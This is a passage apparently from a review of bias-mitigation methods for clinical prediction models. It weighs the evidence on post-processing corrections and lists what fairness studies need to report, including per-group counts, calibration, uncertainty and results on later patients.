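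Eight of the 35 studies used post-processing. Seven recalibrated the scores and one used calibrated equalized odds. Two of the eight are among the three studies that the review lists as ineffective, whereas every study that changed the training data or the training method reported success. These counts are weak evidence against post-processing because the review's list does not consistently reflect changes in disparities. It includes the opioid misuse study by Thompson's team, whose recalibration closed the gap in missed cases, but omits the study by Foryciarz's team, whose recalibration nearly doubled the spread in missed cases. The 35 studies had no common definition of success, and none asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction in disparity would matter.

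*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* reports how often researchers test post-processing, not how well it works. Of the 267 papers that tried to reduce bias, 31 corrected outputs, and 19 of those set separate thresholds for each group. All 467 papers reviewed used retrospective data, and two thirds used only public datasets. Of the 435 papers that measured fairness between groups, 14 checked calibration and nine compared rankings the way FairPOT does. The literature therefore contains little evidence on calibration, which matters most when doctors act on the level of a score, or on ranking, which matters most when they treat patients in order of risk.

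### What a study needs to report

STANDING Together, a collective that issues guidance on health data, recommends that developers evaluate models in the groups relevant to their use and report any method that changes performance across groups. As *FairSelect* notes, this guidance doesn't explain how to choose between methods. *FAIR-CARE* (2025), another evaluation toolkit, adds that most evaluation frameworks cover only a few fairness measures. The cases above suggest what readers need in order to interpret a trade-off:

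- **Counts for each group.** True and false positives before and after correction show whether a gap closed through levelling down. They also let readers recalculate every rate and find errors like those in the biopsy and stigmatizing-language studies.
- **Separate figures for scores and decisions.** The AUC of the scores should appear beside the balanced accuracy of the decisions, each measured before and after.
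- **A fair starting point.** The uncorrected model needs the best single threshold for its purpose, and the correction needs results at several gap sizes, so that readers don't compare a fully closed gap with a partly closed one.
- **The clinical cost.** Where a guideline sets a treatment threshold, this means calibration and net benefit at that threshold. Elsewhere it means the number of extra alerts, or the number of places if the program has a fixed capacity.
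- **Every run, and how the final one was chosen.** Researchers should choose the setting on one set of patients and report its results on another.
- **Uncertainty from patients.** Confidence intervals should come from resampling patients, not training runs or images. The number of ill patients in the smallest group should appear beside each gap.
- **Gaps that the method ignored.** A correction for race should come with results for sex, age and any other attribute the researchers recorded.
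- **Results on later patients.** A random split of the original records would not have revealed that Schrouff and colleagues' correction failed in a second set of intensive care units.

Most of these need no new data. Any team that has calculated a TPR already has the counts, and a hospital that keeps its old scores and outcomes can rerun the comparison itself. Testing on later patients takes longer because the hospital has to wait for enough of them to fall ill. With 50 ill patients a year in the smaller group, measuring a TPR gap to within five points would take more than five years.
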